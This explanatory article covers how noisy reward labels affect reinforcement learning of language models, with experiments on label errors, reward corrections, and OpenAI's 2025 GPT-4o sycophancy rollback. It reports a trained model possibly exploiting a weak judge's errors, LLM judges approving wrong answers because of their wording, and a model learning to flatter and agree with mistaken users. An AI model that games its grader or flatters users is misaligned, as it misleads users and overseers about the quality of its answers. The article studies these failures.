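When half the responses are good, perfect labels give a gap of 2.0, and labels with p at 0.1 and q at 0.2 give about 1.4. Noise shrinks the gap more as the model improves. When only one response in a hundred is bad, rewards from perfect labels hardly vary, so the gap is about 10. With the noisy labels, false rejections keep the rewards varying, so the gap is only about 1.7. In the long run, the share of bad responses falls in proportion to 1/t² without false rejections but only 1/t with them, where t is the training time.

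According to this theory, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, provided the model sometimes gives a good response at the start. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code. They used a program to label the responses and added random errors to the labels. Accuracy on new problems rose when p + q was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

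### Random errors and persistent ones

Most such experiments use tasks where a program can check the answer, so that researchers know the correct label and can corrupt it by a chosen amount. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that the model's code passed, with a penalty for leaving out the code block. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of responses to a problem with a fixed probability, and chose at random again whether to do so each time the problem came up.

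The model scored 0.890 on average late in training with clean rewards. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it stayed within one percentage point of that score, and at 30% it lost about two points. It did much worse at 40% and above. These estimates are rough, because the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise, though. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so the reversal flips the direction of the update but leaves the comparisons intact for the next time. The table shows what happened when 10% of results were wrong in different patterns, and when another language model judged the code without running it. The model being trained scored 0.487 before training.

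| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Clean test results | 0.900 |
| Whole groups reversed | 0.891 |
| One test reversed for every response in the group | 0.893 |
| All tests reversed for one response | 0.864 |
| Single results reversed | 0.854 |
| Judgements by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 |
| Judgements by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 |

Each result outside the first two rows comes from only one or two runs. A user who presses the wrong thumb button mislabels one response, so the fourth row reflects thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels more closely than the main experiment does.

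The judges' errors weren't random. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often correct. During training, the smaller judge's approval of the code kept rising while the true score fell. The model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but Plesner and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

Label errors that recur every time the same answer is checked do more damage than errors redrawn at random each time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, some of which had a wrong reference answer. A program compared the model's answer with the reference, so on those problems it always rejected the correct answer and approved the wrong one that matched the reference. The wrong answer therefore scores higher than the correct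 one on such a problem, even if p + q is well below 1 over the whole dataset.

When 10% of the problems had wrong reference answers, accuracy fell by 1.5%. When all of them did, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9% lower than after clean training, about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in a dataset from earlier work were correct. That work had suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers.

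They also studied real human mistakes, in a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. People wrote the reference answers, but a program gave the reward, so the result doesn't directly measure mistaken approvals.

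### Correcting the reward

If p and q are known and constant, a simple correction restores the right average:

corrected reward = (label − p) ÷ (1 − p − q)

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, an approval counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14, so good responses average exactly 1 and bad ones 0. GRPO's scoring would cancel this correction because it removes any constant shift or scaling, so Cai and colleagues skip that step and use the corrected value directly. They also propose a second correction that needs only q.

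They tested both corrections on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with errors that depended on an answer's format. The checker approved 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% in awkward ones, such as decimals. The same answer to the same problem always got the same label. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model scored 20.3 before training and 17.6 after training without a correction. It scored 31.2 with the first correction and 31.9 with the second.

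The drop to 17.6 is surprising, because p + q was at most 0.65. Even a good answer in an awkward format had an average reward of 0.55, against 0.20 for a bad answer. The permanent labels may partly explain the drop, since a wrong answer that the checker approved once would earn a reward every time the model repeated it. The gain from the corrections could also come partly from bypassing GRPO's usual scoring.

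Zhu and Kang tried the second correction and several other improvements to GRPO on a set of problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. None did noticeably better than plain GRPO, and on MATH-500 all stayed more than 3% below training on clean data. A correction that treats all approvals alike and all rejections alike can't rank a problem's correct answer above the wrong ones if the checker always rejects the correct answer.

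### When the errors favour one kind of response

If error rates vary, the condition p + q < 1 has to hold for each pair of good and bad responses to the same prompt. A bad response with a false-approval rate of 0.6 will be approved more often than a good one with a false-rejection rate of 0.5, even if the average error rates meet the condition.

Automated checkers can mislabel answers because of their wording. Rule-based checkers wrongly reject many correct maths answers, and *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer as the main cause. Language models used as judges wrongly accept answers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such judges approved 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A model that learns from both kinds of checker can increase its reward by changing its wording.

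Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can have a similar bias. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to sycophancy in a model update. The update added a reward based on these ratings, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably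 amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

A model can learn the wrong thing from labels like these even when they look accurate. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations and mistaken in the other 20%, and the model writes one sound and one unsound response to each prompt.

| Situation | Response | Chance of a thumbs-up |
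|---|---|---|
| User is right | Sound, agrees with the user | 0.95 |
| User is right | Unsound, contradicts the user | 0.10 |
| User is mistaken | Sound, contradicts the user | 0.50 |
| User is mistaken | Unsound, agrees with the user | 0.70 |

Averaged over all conversations, q is 0.14 and p is 0.22, so 82% of the labels are correct and the expected reward is 0.64 higher for the sound response than for the unsound one. But the 18% error rate is an average over conversations where the user is mistaken and conversations where the user is not, and it is accurate for neither group. When the user is mistaken, the unsound response earns 0.20 more than the sound one, so the model will learn to agree with mistaken users.

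It is also debatable whether the thumbs-up for flattery is an error, since the user may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed the response. The label is wrong only as an answer to another question, such as whether the response was true or served the user well. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up could therefore be an accurate label of short-term satisfaction but a mistaken one of long-term satisfaction.

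The example also shows how changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose that when the user is mistaken, the main reward scores the sound response 0.3 higher than the unsound one, and two new signals each score it 0.2 lower. Adding either signal alone leaves the sound response ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts it behind by 0.1.

KTO's flat curve would give little protection against raters' bias toward agreeable responses. The curve reduces the influence of labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the others. Approval of agreeable responses is a consistent pattern, so the model would learn it, and the labels that lost influence could include approvals of true but unwelcome responses.

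OpenAI's trial of the update on a small group of users didn't reveal the problem either. The measures it uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between responses. A model that has learned a bias from its training labels will tend to score well on a test with the same bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

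### A standard that changes with the prompt

For a language model, the standard that a response must meet in the approval curve described earlier depends on the request. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) points out that people demand more precision from a factual answer than from creative writing. With the curve's τ set to 1, a response worth 2 has a 27% chance of approval if the standard is 3, as it might be for a question about a medicine, and a 73% chance if the standard is 1, as it might be for a limerick. A thumbs-down on the medical answer and a thumbs-up on the limerick therefore don't show that the limerick was better.

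GRPO avoids part of this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt. KTO is more exposed because in practice it uses one reference point for a whole batch. A prompt whose responses are judged strictly could then get so many thumbs-down that training lowers the probability of even the best available response. Standards also differ between people, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO, with its default weights, settles disagreements in favour of the majority.

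Comparisons can't reveal the standard a response must meet to be acceptable, because one response can be preferred to another even when both are unacceptable. Rho and Lee therefore let people reject every response. They train a network to estimate a response's value minus the standard for its prompt, which is above zero when the response is good enough. The network doesn't need to estimate the value and the standard separately.

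This is useful when a system writes several responses and shows the user only the one with the highest estimated reward. On a hard prompt, that response may only be the least bad. Writing more responses makes it more likely that an imperfect check will pass a bad one. If every response is unacceptable and the network wrongly passes 5% of them, the chance that at least one passes is 5% for one response but 81% for 32.

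Rho and Lee's system instead generates responses in small batches and stops when one clears a threshold. With a strict threshold, it can decline to answer or refer the user to a person. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, this led the system to accept 70% fewer unacceptable responses than always taking the best one. Settings chosen for speed made the system more than 22% faster on average. Sentiment is a much simpler standard than the ones people apply to a chatbot's advice.

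The estimate also depends on which labels the designer keeps. Rho and Lee warn against balancing the numbers of acceptances and rejections. If the designer discards nine rejections in ten, the odds of acceptance in the remaining data are ten times too high, and a response that 25% of people would accept appears to have a 77% chance of acceptance. Chatbot users can cause a similar distortion by choosing which responses to rate. If they are ten times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, the labels will make the model look far worse than it is, and the size of the error will vary between prompts if their rating habits do.
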